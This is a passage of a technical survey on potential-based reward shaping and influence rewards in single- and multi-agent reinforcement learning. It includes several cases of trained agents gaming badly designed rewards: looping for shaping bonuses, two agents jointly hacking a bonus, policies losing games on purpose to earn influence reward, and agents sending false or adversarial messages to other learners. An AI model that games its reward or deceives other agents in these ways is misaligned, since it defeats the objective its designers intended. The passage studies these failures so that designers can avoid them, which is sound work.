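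That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value. Nearly all learners choose actions by comparing Q-values, and these learners will behave identically. A fixed potential therefore acts as an initial guess that influences where the agent explores first and that experience then corrects.

Potential-based shaping guides exploration without adding a new objective. For instance, a potential of 0.5 for having the ball sends an untrained player after the ball. If having it never leads to a goal, the player's estimates fall and it stops chasing the ball. An ordinary bonus of 0.5 for each touch would keep drawing the player to the ball, because the bonus is part of the return that the player is learning to predict.

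Wiewiora's proof concerns algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, and it requires a potential that stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming an exact equivalence for neural networks.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best play. With it, the best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has less, so the agent could judge a move without waiting for the end of the game. Designers don't know these values, but they can approximate them. In one of the original experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent had five subgoals, which were to collect numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was the negative of the estimated remaining journey, so each subgoal raised it by a fifth of the estimated total. This rewards subgoals without changing the task, and Ng, Harada and Russell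 report that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

A designer may also want to encourage an action, such as voting for the player with the most evidence against them. The potential then becomes Φ(s, a), and each action's Q-value falls by that action's potential. If Φ is 0.3 for the recommended vote and 0 for the others, a fully trained agent would rate the recommended vote 0.3 too low and might avoid it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) reports that the method's inventors knew the agent must add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. A later method tried to turn other rewards into potentials of this type, but Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that it does not preserve the best policy in general.

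### The end of the game

The proof requires the potential to be zero in the final state. Otherwise γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the return, and the agent can increase this term by choosing where to finish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With any γ above about 0.1, the agent prefers the ending with no true reward.

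The same mistake can be harder to notice in a match with a time limit. In the earlier hill example, a team that stayed on the hill until time ran out would draw and get a true reward of 0, while attacking earned 0.2 on average. In this version, a potential of 0.5 for holding the hill replaces the reward per step, and γ is 1.

| | True reward | Training return if Φ is still 0.5 at the final whistle | Training return if Φ is 0 at the final whistle |
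|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the hill | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A team that attacks loses 0.5 when it leaves the hill. If a team that stays can keep its 0.5 when the match ends, staying gives a higher return, and the agents learn to draw. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the match makes the team that stays lose the 0.5 too, so attacking is again better by 0.2. If the potential isn't set to zero, any potential above 0.2 makes staying better than attacking.

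The checkpoint reward in Google Research Football has this fault. Let Φ be 0.1 times the number of regions the team has already been rewarded for, and treat the list of those regions as part of the state. Without discounting, the checkpoint reward is the change in Φ, except that the team keeps the total at the end of the match. A team that crosses all ten regions and loses 1–0 therefore finishes on 0, level with a team that draws 0–0 without crossing any. If the total were subtracted at the end, the losing team would finish on −1.

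Grześ applies the rule to every state in which a training game stops, including games that the designer simply cuts short. A reasonable exception is for learners that treat a cut-off as a pause and add their own estimate of what the rest of the game was worth. For these learners, the potential should stay as it is. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential unchanged at their time limit of 324 steps. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduced the leftover term to at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential, but with γ = 1 it would not have shrunk.

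Grześ also shows that a non-zero final potential can create a new Nash equilibrium in a two-player game.

### A mismatched discount factor

The γ in the shaping formula must be the learner's discount factor. Parr (2024) says in *Shaping*, a set of Brown University slides, that designers sometimes leave γ out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward.

Suppose that the hill match has no time limit, the learner's γ is 0.99, and an attack is decided in a single step. With the correct formula, holding the hill gives a shaping reward of −(1 − 0.99) × 0.5 = −0.005 per step, for a discounted total of −0.5 if the team stays forever. Attacking is better, with an expected return of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. With the simplified formula, which omits the discount, holding gives 0 and attacking still gives −0.3, so the team stays on the hill. The simplified formula gives the agent an extra (1 − γ)Φ for every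 step it spends in a promising state, so the agent has a reason to delay the end of the match.

If the learner doesn't discount, as is common with language models, the correct shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Using γ = 0.99 in the shaping term would then be the opposite mistake, because it would penalize the agent for every step it spends in a good position.

### Clipped and rescaled rewards

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is harmless. So is multiplying only the shaping reward by a constant, because a constant times a potential is another potential. Problems arise when the program treats gains and losses differently, as can happen when rewards are clipped. Many training programs do this, replacing any reward outside a range such as −1 to 1 with the nearest limit. If an agent follows a loop in which the potential rises by 1 twice and then falls by 2, the shaping rewards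 should add up to zero when there is no discounting. Clipping changes the −2 to −1, so the agent earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 each time around.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the extreme case, in which losses in potential count as zero. Their agent starts in one corner of a nine-by-nine grid and must reach the opposite corner through the only gap in a line of wall or lava, seeing only a small square around itself. They compared shaping that used the straight-line distance to the goal as a potential with a bonus that used the same distance but rewarded progress without penalizing retreat. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever earned about 2, while the true reward for reaching the goal was less than 1. After training, the agents moved in loops in almost every game.

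Automatic reward rescaling is a milder problem. Some programs divide each reward by a running measure of how much the returns vary. If that measure changes between when the agent gains potential and when it loses it, the two shaping rewards no longer cancel exactly.

Adding a constant c to every reward can also do damage. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is equivalent to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). If the program also adds c on the last step, the final state has a non-zero potential. For example, adding 0.01 to every reward with γ = 0.99 gives every state, including the last, a potential of −1 and makes longer games more valuable.

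### The same optimum, but different training results

Even when the designer gets all of this right, the theorem does not limit how long learning takes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. Parr finds some comfort in the damage being limited, because the best policy remains the best, but that only helps an agent that trains long enough to find it.

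Even an ideal potential can fail if the agent's Q-values start too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the true value of every state as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent quickly learned a good route when all its Q-values started at zero, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on one after 100,000 steps. If the starting values are too high, every untried action looks better than the best known one, so the agent keeps trying them all. If they are too low, it tends to repeat whichever action it tried first.

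They also note that potential-based shaping can penalize small improvements. If Φ(s) is 0.8 and γ is 0.99, a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.008 earns a negative shaping reward. In a long match where each good move helps only slightly, a beginner would be penalized for most of its good moves. Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can correct this without changing the ranking of policies, but it also changes the reward for the final step, sometimes in an unhelpful direction.

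The grid experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar show how much the results can vary. They compared the straight-line potential with one based on the shortest path around the obstacles. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps. The table gives the average final success rate and the number of runs that never learned, meaning they finished below 10 per cent.

| | Lava, 7×7 view: success | Never learned | Wall, 5×5 view: success | Never learned |
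|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 76% | 1 | 96% | 0 |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 | 93% | 0 |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 | 68% | 3 |

In the lava task, the agent's main difficulty was finding the gap. The shortest-path potential leads the agent to the gap, while the straight-line potential can lead it up to the lava and then penalize it for moving sideways. The shortest-path potential did better in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, and it did better again with the smaller view.

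The straight-line potential also made deaths more common early in training. Potentials in this experiment rose from −1 at the start towards zero at the goal, and stepping into lava ended the game, which set the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned an immediate shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole game, dying and reaching the goal bring the same total shaping reward, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet. In the first 500,000 steps, agents with the larger view died in 53 per cent of games with this potential and in 23 per cent without shaping. In a competitive game, a negative potential could similarly encourage a team to lose quickly. A team with a potential of −0.8 would receive a shaping reward of 0.8 as it lost, which would reduce the immediate penalty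 for defeat to 0.2.

The three failures in the wall task are harder to explain. In those runs, agents collected more undiscounted reward in games that ran out of time than in games that reached the goal (about 2.6 against 2.1), because a negative potential adds a small positive reward on every step. The researchers suspected that this had taught the agents to loop, so they added 1 to the potential, which turned the per-step reward into a penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned the task. The researchers conclude that the per-step reward alone doesn't explain the failures, and they leave the cause open. Three failures in ten runs could also be partly bad luck, and the difference in learning speed from the unshaped agents was not statistically significant. But all ten unshaped agents learned this task, so a designer who had trained only with the shortest-path potential might have wrongly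 concluded that the game was too hard.

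## What the shaping guarantee means when several agents learn

Potential-based shaping leaves a single learner's best policy unchanged. When several agents learn, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the guarantee has to concern best responses and Nash equilibria. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that this kind of shaping doesn't change the set of Nash equilibria. But it can change which equilibrium the agents reach, for better or worse.

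### From best responses to equilibria

The proof takes one agent, i, and freezes the policies of all the others. Agent i then faces an environment with fixed rules, so the single-agent calculation applies. If Φᵢ is the agent's potential function, its shaped return is

Gᵢ′ = Gᵢ − Φᵢ(s₀).

Shaping subtracts the same amount from agent i's return under every policy, so its best responses stay the same. Shaping agent i's rewards doesn't alter the other agents' rewards, so their best responses stay the same too. The same argument applies to each agent, so the true and shaped rewards have the same equilibria. This holds even if the agents have different potentials or some have none.

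Lu and colleagues proved the same result by a different method, explicitly requiring final states to have zero potential. They also extended the necessity result to games by adding players whose actions have no effect to the three-state task from the previous section. This extension therefore adds little about interaction between players.

The theorem rules out the bonus of 3, which made hunting stag alone a best response. It also rules out a potential-based version of the helpful bonus of 1. The Stag Hunt lasts one move, so every choice leads from the start state to the end state and earns the same shaping reward, −Φ(s₀). A potential can influence agents' choices only in a game with intermediate states.

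### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Under standard conditions, a single Q-learner eventually finds the best policy, so shaping affects only how long that takes. When several agents learn together, there may be more than one equilibrium, and their early experiences can determine which one they reach. Devlin and Kudenko extended Wiewiora's result to this case, showing that with a fixed potential, a shaped agent behaves exactly like an unshaped agent that starts with the potentials as its Q-values. Shaping one agent therefore changes its early actions, which changes what the other agents experience.

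They demonstrated this with a small game in which two agents share every reward. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe state and a risky one. The safe state leads to a reward of 9. In the risky state, the agents each choose a or b at the same time, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't.

The good potential assigned 5 to the start, 10 to the risky state, 15 to a match and 0 elsewhere. The bad potential assigned 15 to a mismatch instead of a match. For comparison, another pair of agents received bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the start, the risky state and the mismatch, and these bonuses were not potential-based. The agents used Q-learning with γ = 1, and each condition had 100 runs of 100,000 games.

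| Added reward | Where the agents settled |
|---|---|
| None | Matching 72% of the time, otherwise the safe route |
| Good potential | Matching 100% of the time |
| Bad potential | The safe route, with no matching |
| Bonuses that are not potential-based | Mismatching |

The bonuses led both agents to hack the reward together. Excluding the 5 earned in every game, a mismatch earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 in training, a match earned 20 and the safe route earned 9. Neither agent could earn more in training by changing its behavior alone, although their true reward for a mismatch was −10.

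The bad potential never led to mismatching, but it kept the agents from reaching the best outcome. It also made them settle sooner, after about 10,000 games instead of the 29,000 that unshaped agents needed. Faster convergence is therefore a poor sign that a potential is good. Agents with the good potential were more likely to match after 2,000 games than unshaped agents were at any point.

Devlin and Kudenko count the safe route as an equilibrium, but this depends on what agent 2 would do in the risky state. If agent 2 would always choose action a there, agent 1 could enter the risky state, also choose a, and earn 10 instead of 9. The safe route is agent 1's best response only if agent 2 would choose each action at least 5 per cent of the time. Agents that settle on the safe route may have stopped exploring before reaching an equilibrium. The theorem still holds, but the experiment is weaker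 evidence than it seems for the claim that learners end up only at equilibria.

A rerun in Devlin's doctoral thesis, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2013), casts doubt on the labels "good" and "bad". It lowered the safe reward to 5, used γ = 0.99 and trained for only 500 games. Unshaped agents learned to match less than 10 per cent of the time. The potential that favoured a mismatch did better on average than the one that favoured a match, because it drew the agents into the risky state, where they discovered that matching was rewarded. A third potential, which favoured the safe route, made the agents take it every time.

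The lower safe reward can't explain why the unshaped agents did so much worse, because it makes entering the risky state worthwhile if the agents match more than 75 per cent of the time, down from 95 per cent. The shorter training and different learning settings are more likely causes. The effect of a potential on the final outcome therefore can't be inferred from the potential alone.

Language models can also settle on poor equilibria. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), 90 per cent of the baseline runs of a repeated Stag Hunt ended with both agents hunting hare. When one agent was trained to steer the other's learning, both consistently hunted stag. This technique is also called shaping, but it is different from reward shaping.

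### Keeping and taking the ball

RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, is a larger test. A team of keepers tries to hold the ball in a small area while a team of takers, with one fewer player, tries to win it. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko reported their KeepAway experiments in *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* (2011), and Devlin's thesis describes them at length.

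In the first experiments, three keepers played against two takers with a hand-written strategy and learned where to move when they didn't have the ball. Their ordinary reward was the time they kept the ball, with a penalty of 50 for losing it. The potential was the sum of the distances from the keeper nearest the ball to the other two, since players who spread out are harder to mark. Each condition had 30 runs. With one description of the state, the shaped keepers ended up holding the ball significantly longer (p = 1 × 10⁻⁸). With another, they also did better, and Devlin calls the difference significant, but p was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

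The researchers then trained two takers against three hand-written keepers, on pitches of four sizes. Some takers learned with a potential that encouraged them to spread out, some with one that encouraged one player to tackle and the other to mark, and some with both.

| Pitch | Shaped takers compared with unshaped takers |
|---|---|
| 20 × 20 m and 30 × 30 m | No significant difference |
| 40 × 40 m | Better at first, level after 2 hours of training, worse after 8 |
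| 50 × 50 m | Much better at first, no significant difference after 11 hours |

On the 40-metre pitch, shaping looked worth keeping after one hour of training but not after eight. It was more useful in larger teams. With three takers against four keepers, and with four against five, takers with the spreading-out potential finished significantly ahead of unshaped takers on both of the larger pitches. The tackling and marking roles helped less, perhaps because the researchers had designed them for two players.

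These results measure how long the keepers held the ball and exclude the shaping reward, so the gains and losses are real changes in play. They are weaker evidence that the shaped and unshaped teams reached different equilibria, because the researchers did not freeze all but one player's policy to test whether that player could do better.

The experiments also went beyond the 2011 proof in two ways. The role potentials depended on actions as well as states, and Devlin and Kudenko expected their result to extend to such potentials but had not proved it. Episodes ended after a finite time, and Devlin notes that the guarantee then holds only if the final potential is zero.

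### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to change a potential as training goes on, for example because a program is learning it from the agents' own games. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that this is safe if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent entered state s, and t′ the time at which it entered s′. The agent gains a state's potential on entering and must lose the same number on leaving. The program therefore has to store the potential it used on arrival.

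Suppose that γ is 1 and a team gains 0.5 for taking a hill. While the team is there, the program lowers the hill's potential to 0.3. If the program subtracts the stored 0.5 when the team leaves, the two rewards cancel. If it subtracts the current 0.3 instead, the team keeps 0.2. The team could then gain 0.2 per visit by repeatedly taking and leaving the hill, as long as the potential falls during each visit and recovers while the team is away.

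With the stored numbers, the shaped return is again the true return minus the potential at the start, so the proofs about best policies and equilibria still hold. Shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing different starting Q-values, because no starting value can account for later changes.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with potentials that never converged. In single-agent maze experiments, one agent received a new random potential between 0 and 50 for each state it entered. Another received a random potential between 0 and its distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. In 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, both learned the shortest route, which was 41 steps, but more slowly than an agent without shaping. Earlier researchers had thought that the agent could not converge until the potential did.

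They then tried random potentials in the two-agent game, with the safe reward at 5. One version drew every potential from 0 to 50, while the other drew from 35 to 50 for a mismatch and from 0 to 15 for every other state. With either version, the agents learned to match more often than without shaping, and they never settled on mismatching. Since these potentials held no useful knowledge of the game, they probably helped by making the agents explore more. The same kind of noise slowed learning in the maze, which has no inferior equilibrium to escape.

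Recent systems rely on this theorem. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained all eleven players of a team in Google Research Football. They computed the potential with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, by comparing an image of the game with a short description of good play. Every 50 rounds of training, a larger model selected the next description based on a replay.

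Teams trained without this potential stopped improving against the harder scripted opponent after about 15 million steps. One player dribbled towards the goal while the others gathered at the edge of the pitch. The shaped team won more often and passed in organized sequences. The researchers also tested separate descriptions for attack, defence, dribbling and formation, keeping the same one throughout training, and the style of play matched the description used. Shaping therefore seems to determine which of several workable policies a team learns. But training ended after about 28 million steps, so some of the difference in style may come from unfinished learning.

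*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2012 theorem for a potential based on comparisons between teammates. At each step, a model that reads images and text compares the robots' camera views in pairs and judges which robot is contributing more. A statistical method turns these judgments into a score for each robot, and the scores are used as the potentials. Abboud and Gal cite the 2011 equilibrium result as background to their method.

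### How far the guarantee reaches

In practice, training usually reaches an approximate equilibrium at best, in which no agent can gain more than some small amount ε by changing its policy alone. Shaping preserves approximate equilibria too. Devlin observes that shaping leaves intact any property that depends only on differences between returns, and an agent's gain from changing its policy is such a difference. If an agent could gain at most 0.02 before shaping, it can gain at most 0.02 afterwards.

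Shaping can change the percentage by which an agent falls short of its best response. An agent that earns 0.9 when its best response would earn 1.0 is 10 per cent short. With a starting potential of −9, the two returns become 9.9 and 10, and the shortfall is 1 per cent. A rule that stops training when agents' shaped returns are within 1 per cent of a best response could therefore stop much too early.

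The theorem also does not guarantee that agents will reach an equilibrium, even an approximate one. Learners can cycle, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, so Devlin and Kudenko's claim that individual learners will converge to an equilibrium given enough time is too strong. Garrido-Merchán lists impossibility results showing that no "uncoupled" learning method, in which each agent adjusts without knowing the others' rewards, converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

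The cancellation happens within each game, whoever the opponents are, so it holds even if the agents never converge. An agent's average training return therefore equals its average true return minus its average starting potential. If that starting potential stays the same, the training return can't rise while the true return falls, so correct potential-based shaping rules out reward hacking even in a training run that cycles forever. But the agents can still settle on a poor outcome, as they did with the bad potential.

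The effect of shaping also depends on the learning method. Q-learners update on each shaping reward as it arrives, so a potential can redirect their early play. Some other methods update only after the game ends, using the whole return that followed each action. For these methods, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the return after every action taken in state s, so the comparison between actions doesn't change. By this reasoning, shaping would change how noisy their learning is but not its average direction, and would have much less influence on which equilibrium the agents reach.

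Another agent may also be able to manipulate a potential. If a team has a potential of 0.5 for holding a hill, an opponent could leave the hill undefended as bait. The team loses the 0.5 again by the end of the game, so the bait doesn't change its best response. But early in training the team hasn't learned this, and an opponent that learns faster can take advantage. The opponent's policy then adapts to a team that chases hills, which may affect the policies both sides finally learn.

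This reasoning applies to any series of numbers, including scores that depend on other agents' behaviour or on what they say they believe. It needs three conditions, which follow from the formula:

- the agent can't influence its own first number;
- each number is fixed before the agent chooses its next action;
- the last number is zero.

In tasks like those of Wang and colleagues, where robots can drop out before the end, the last condition must hold for each robot separately. A robot's potential has to reach zero on its own last step, or the robot keeps whatever score it had when it left.

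### Potential differences as the whole reward

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) applies ideas from potential-based shaping to a simulated factory and compares several reward schemes. Up to eight agents carry items around a five-by-five grid of machines. Each item needs four processing tasks, most cells can hold only one agent, and a game lasts at most 50 steps.

| Scheme | Rewards and penalties |
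|---|---|
| r0 | +5 for completing an item, −0.1 per step |
| r1 | +1 for each finished task, −0.1 per step |
| r2, r3, r4 | r1 plus one penalty: for operating machines, for leaving the paths or for collisions |
| r5 | r1 plus all three penalties, and another for ignoring an emergency stop |
| rx | r1 plus the path penalty at first, with other penalties added during training |

The agents failed to learn with r0, in which rewards were rare. With four agents, r5 reduced rule violations without slowing the work. With eight, it also reduced violations, but under all three learning algorithms the agents took longer to finish than with r1. Adding the penalties gradually, as in rx, reduced violations nearly as much, and with one of the algorithms the agents also worked about as fast as with r1.

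In an emergency, an agent could finish sooner by ignoring the stop signal. Six agents trained with r5 obeyed the signal but did not finish within 50 steps. With rx, they finished with few violations. Both rewards ended with the same penalties, so the difference came from the order in which the agents met them.

In the first three sets of experiments, the shaping formula used γ = 1 while the agents learned with γ = 0.95, so the theorem did not apply. Ritz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it made little practical difference, because the emergency experiment worked with γ = 1 for both shaping and learning. But that experiment also had a different number of agents and a different task, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor.

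A more basic problem is that the researchers left out the true reward and used changes in the potential as the whole reward. With γ = 1 in the formula, these changes are just the task rewards and penalties in the table, so the first three sets of experiments are evidence about ordinary intermediate rewards. When the two discount factors match and the final potential is zero, as in the emergency experiment, every policy should earn the same total, −Φ(s₀), so an agent that completes its item would earn no more than one that never moves.

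The agents in that experiment learned useful behaviour anyway. If the program applied the formula in full, their success can't have come from a higher total reward. They may have been acting on early estimates that further training would have erased. Keeping a separate terminal reward for finished items would have avoided the problem, because the potential could then guide the agents without defining their goal.

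## Rewards for influencing other agents' actions

A designer can also reward an agent for changing what other agents do, in the hope that agents who respond to one another will coordinate better. The best-known influence reward, from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), raised scores in both of the main games tested. But the formula measures only how much another agent's behaviour changes, and an agent can increase that without helping anyone. The reward is also not a difference in potentials, so the shaping guarantees don't cover it.

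### How the calculation works

Suppose agent k acts first, and agent j sees k's action before choosing its own. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the probabilities of j's possible actions, given what k actually did.
2. Replace k's action with others that it could have taken, called counterfactual actions, and find j's probabilities after each. Their average, weighted by how likely k was to take each action, is j's marginal policy. It describes how j would act without knowing k's choice.
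3. Measure the KL divergence of the first set of probabilities from the second.

If several agents can respond to k, the program adds up the results:

cₖ = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ], where p(aⱼ | sⱼ) = Σ p(aⱼ | ãₖ, sⱼ) p(ãₖ | sⱼ).

Here sⱼ is what j can observe, and the second sum runs over k's possible actions ãₖ. Agent k's total reward is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game itself (the environmental reward) and α and β are weights.

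For example, k goes left or right, and j goes the same way 90 per cent of the time. If k picks each side equally often, j's marginal policy is 50–50, and either move earns k about 0.53 bits. If k goes left 90 per cent of the time, j goes left 82 per cent of the time overall, so going left earns k only 0.04 bits, while going right earns 1.79. The rare move earns about fifty times as much as the common one, although j follows both equally reliably.

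The reward averages 0.53 bits over k's choices in the first case and 0.21 bits in the second. Jaques and colleagues prove that this average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

### Experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Both games have five agents, who earn +1 for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking depletes the orchard. An agent can also give up 1 point of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Each agent does better in the short run by being selfish, but all of them do better if they cooperate. Neither game has a winner, so the researchers judged success by the group's total environmental reward, which excludes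 the reward for influence.

In the first experiment, only some agents received the influence reward, and those agents always moved first. In the second, agents sent each other symbols from a small vocabulary and earned the reward when a symbol changed another agent's next action. In the third, each agent learned a model of the other agents and used it to estimate its influence on them, so it no longer needed access to their policies.

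The table shows the final group reward. A3C is the standard learning algorithm without an influence reward. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalizes unequal rewards and requires agents to see each other's rewards.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
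| Influence with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat A3C in both games, though none beat inequity aversion in both. Letting agents see one another's actions also helped, but less than adding the influence reward. These results come from the best settings in a random search, with five runs each. The researchers excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because one fewer picker made the group's total misleadingly high. The influence agents still did better when they weighted the total by how equally the agents shared it.

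One influencer in Cleanup earned its reward in an unexpected way. It moved only to go after an apple, while the other agents wandered about as they waited. When it moved, agents who couldn't see the apples could infer that one had appeared, and they changed course. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees. The signal was useful, and the agent did not have to give up any apples to send it.

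In the message experiment, the best setting for Cleanup had α = 0 for the policy that chose messages, so that policy learned from the influence reward alone. In Harvest, the best setting kept the environmental reward for that policy. The policies that chose physical actions learned from environmental reward in both games, so the true objective still affected the messages indirectly, through the listeners' responses.

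The third version gave an agent influence reward only when the other agent was in view, because its predictions of that agent were more accurate then. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider acceptable because people also like to be near others. In a game where a team needs to spread out, however, staying close together would be a separate cause of bad play.

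### Why a perfectly reliable leader earns nothing

In the left–right example, k earned less influence as it became more predictable. To see how far this can go, suppose that k has one action that wins and one that loses, and that j copies whatever k does. If k plays the winning action with probability p, j's marginal policy also chooses it with probability p. Using natural logarithms, k's influence is −ln p when it plays the winning action and −ln(1 − p) when it plays the losing one. The average is

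H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is the entropy of k's own choice. An agent that always plays the winning action therefore earns no influence, even though its partner follows it every time. An agent that tosses a coin earns 0.69, the most possible, and wins half its games.

If a win is worth α, k's expected training return is αp + βH(p). This is highest when α = β ln(p / (1 − p)), or

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α/β)).

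| α/β | Share of games won under the best training policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

When α and β are both 1, the best training policy loses 27 per cent of its games on purpose. Its average reward is 1.31, compared with 1 for a policy that always wins. With a partner that copies perfectly, the influence reward is the same as an entropy bonus, so a designer would need to keep it small for the same reason.

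The reassuring result for α = 10β applies only to a game with a single move. If k makes 100 moves before the game is decided and j copies each one, k can earn an influence reward of up to 69β by choosing its moves at random, compared with 10β for a win.

Some useful leaders avoid this problem. In the formula, the weights on k's possible actions depend on what j can see, so k can play well every time and still earn influence if its best action changes in ways that j can't foresee. The apple signaller earned influence this way, because its movements depended on apples that the others couldn't see. If a program instead weights the counterfactual actions by k's own policy, which also depends on what only k can see, even this agent would earn less as its choices became certain.

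### Influence that does harm or makes no difference

As in the earlier vote between Blue and Green, KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is for the better, so k can earn an influence reward by blocking a corridor and making j turn back. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in a game where a team hunts prey. One hunter strongly affects a teammate's route, but the new route leaves the team in a worse position to catch the prey.

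The formula also leaves out how much the change matters. Suppose j must choose between two identical doors and follows k's advice. If j was equally likely to use either door before hearing the advice, k earns one bit, the same as it would if one door led to victory and the other to defeat.

Jaques and colleagues similarly warn that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the game and on the balance between the two rewards. They also argue that influence is probably necessary for coordination, as when two agents carry an object together. These points are compatible because agents that coordinate badly also influence each other. In a rescue game in *PMIC* (2022), the agents' behaviour could be more strongly correlated when they rescued the wrong targets than when they rescued the right one. Two methods that always maximized mutual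 information were more likely to settle on the wrong targets than a method that sometimes weakened the correlation.

### Will listeners ignore useless messages?

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid the problem of harmful influence. A message can't physically block another agent. The listener learns how to act only from environmental reward, so it should respond to a message only if the message contains useful information.

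They offer some evidence for this. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more environmental reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the messages from the quality of training, because agents in a successful run may both collect more apples and respond better to messages.

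The argument can fail even for an ideal listener, because a listener that gets the same reward from two actions, like j at the identical doors, loses nothing by following a useless message. The argument also assumes that the listener keeps learning, learns well and is rewarded for the same outcome as the sender.

A listener whose policy is frozen can't learn to ignore false messages. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) describes a self-interested agent trained for 6 million steps among cooperative agents with frozen policies. Its gains were direct losses for the team, mostly because it sent false messages. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports similar lying, but when the cooperative agents in that experiment resumed training, they recovered their performance and the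 self-interested agent did significantly worse. The senders in both experiments learned from task rewards, not influence rewards, so the results bear only on how listeners respond. They support Jaques and colleagues' argument for listeners that continue to learn.

If a message stops being useful, however, the sender keeps earning the influence reward until the listener has lost enough reward to change its policy. This could take much of training if the listener learns slowly.

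Some learners are vulnerable even when they train with the useless messages from the start. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) studied a sender that could only add numbers to a learner's observations. These numbers had no effect on the game or its rewards, and they contained nothing the learner couldn't already see. The researchers proved that such a sender has no effect on a learner that stores separate values for every situation and starts with the same policy for every message. A learner guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it, though perhaps more slowly.

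Neural networks have no such guarantee, because learning about one situation changes how they behave in others. Lu and colleagues trained senders that could seriously disrupt a network's learning in simple control tasks. In one task, the sender could later steer a robot arm to a target the sender chose. The sender needed a very large number of complete training runs to find these messages, and it was trained to do harm or take control, so an ordinary influence reward might never produce anything similar. But the result disproves the general claim that learning from environmental reward alone makes a listener ignore useless messages.

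When agents are opponents, the same argument implies that an influence reward can teach an agent to reveal its plans. Suppose an attacker chooses left or right, and a defender stops the attack by guessing the side. Without messages, the attacker wins half the time. If the defender responds only to useful messages, the attacker can gain lasting influence only by revealing its plans. An honest attacker earns 0.69β per round and always loses, while a silent one earns 0.5α, so honesty earns more training reward when β is above about 0.72α. Against a frozen defender that trusts its messages, the attacker would earn even more by lying, because it would receive the influence reward and also win.

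Jaques and colleagues' agents met repeatedly, so an agent that lied would have lost influence over time. The researchers say this may not hold when agents interact only once.

### Weighting influence by its value

An obvious repair is to take account of what the influence achieves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, compared two rewards for teams that have to find a rare success. The first, EITI, measures how agent 1 affects what happens to agent 2, instead of what agent 2 chooses:

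log [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ].

The top line is the probability of agent 2's next state when the calculation includes agent 1's state and action. The bottom line leaves agent 1 out. The second reward, EDTI, adds a measure of value:

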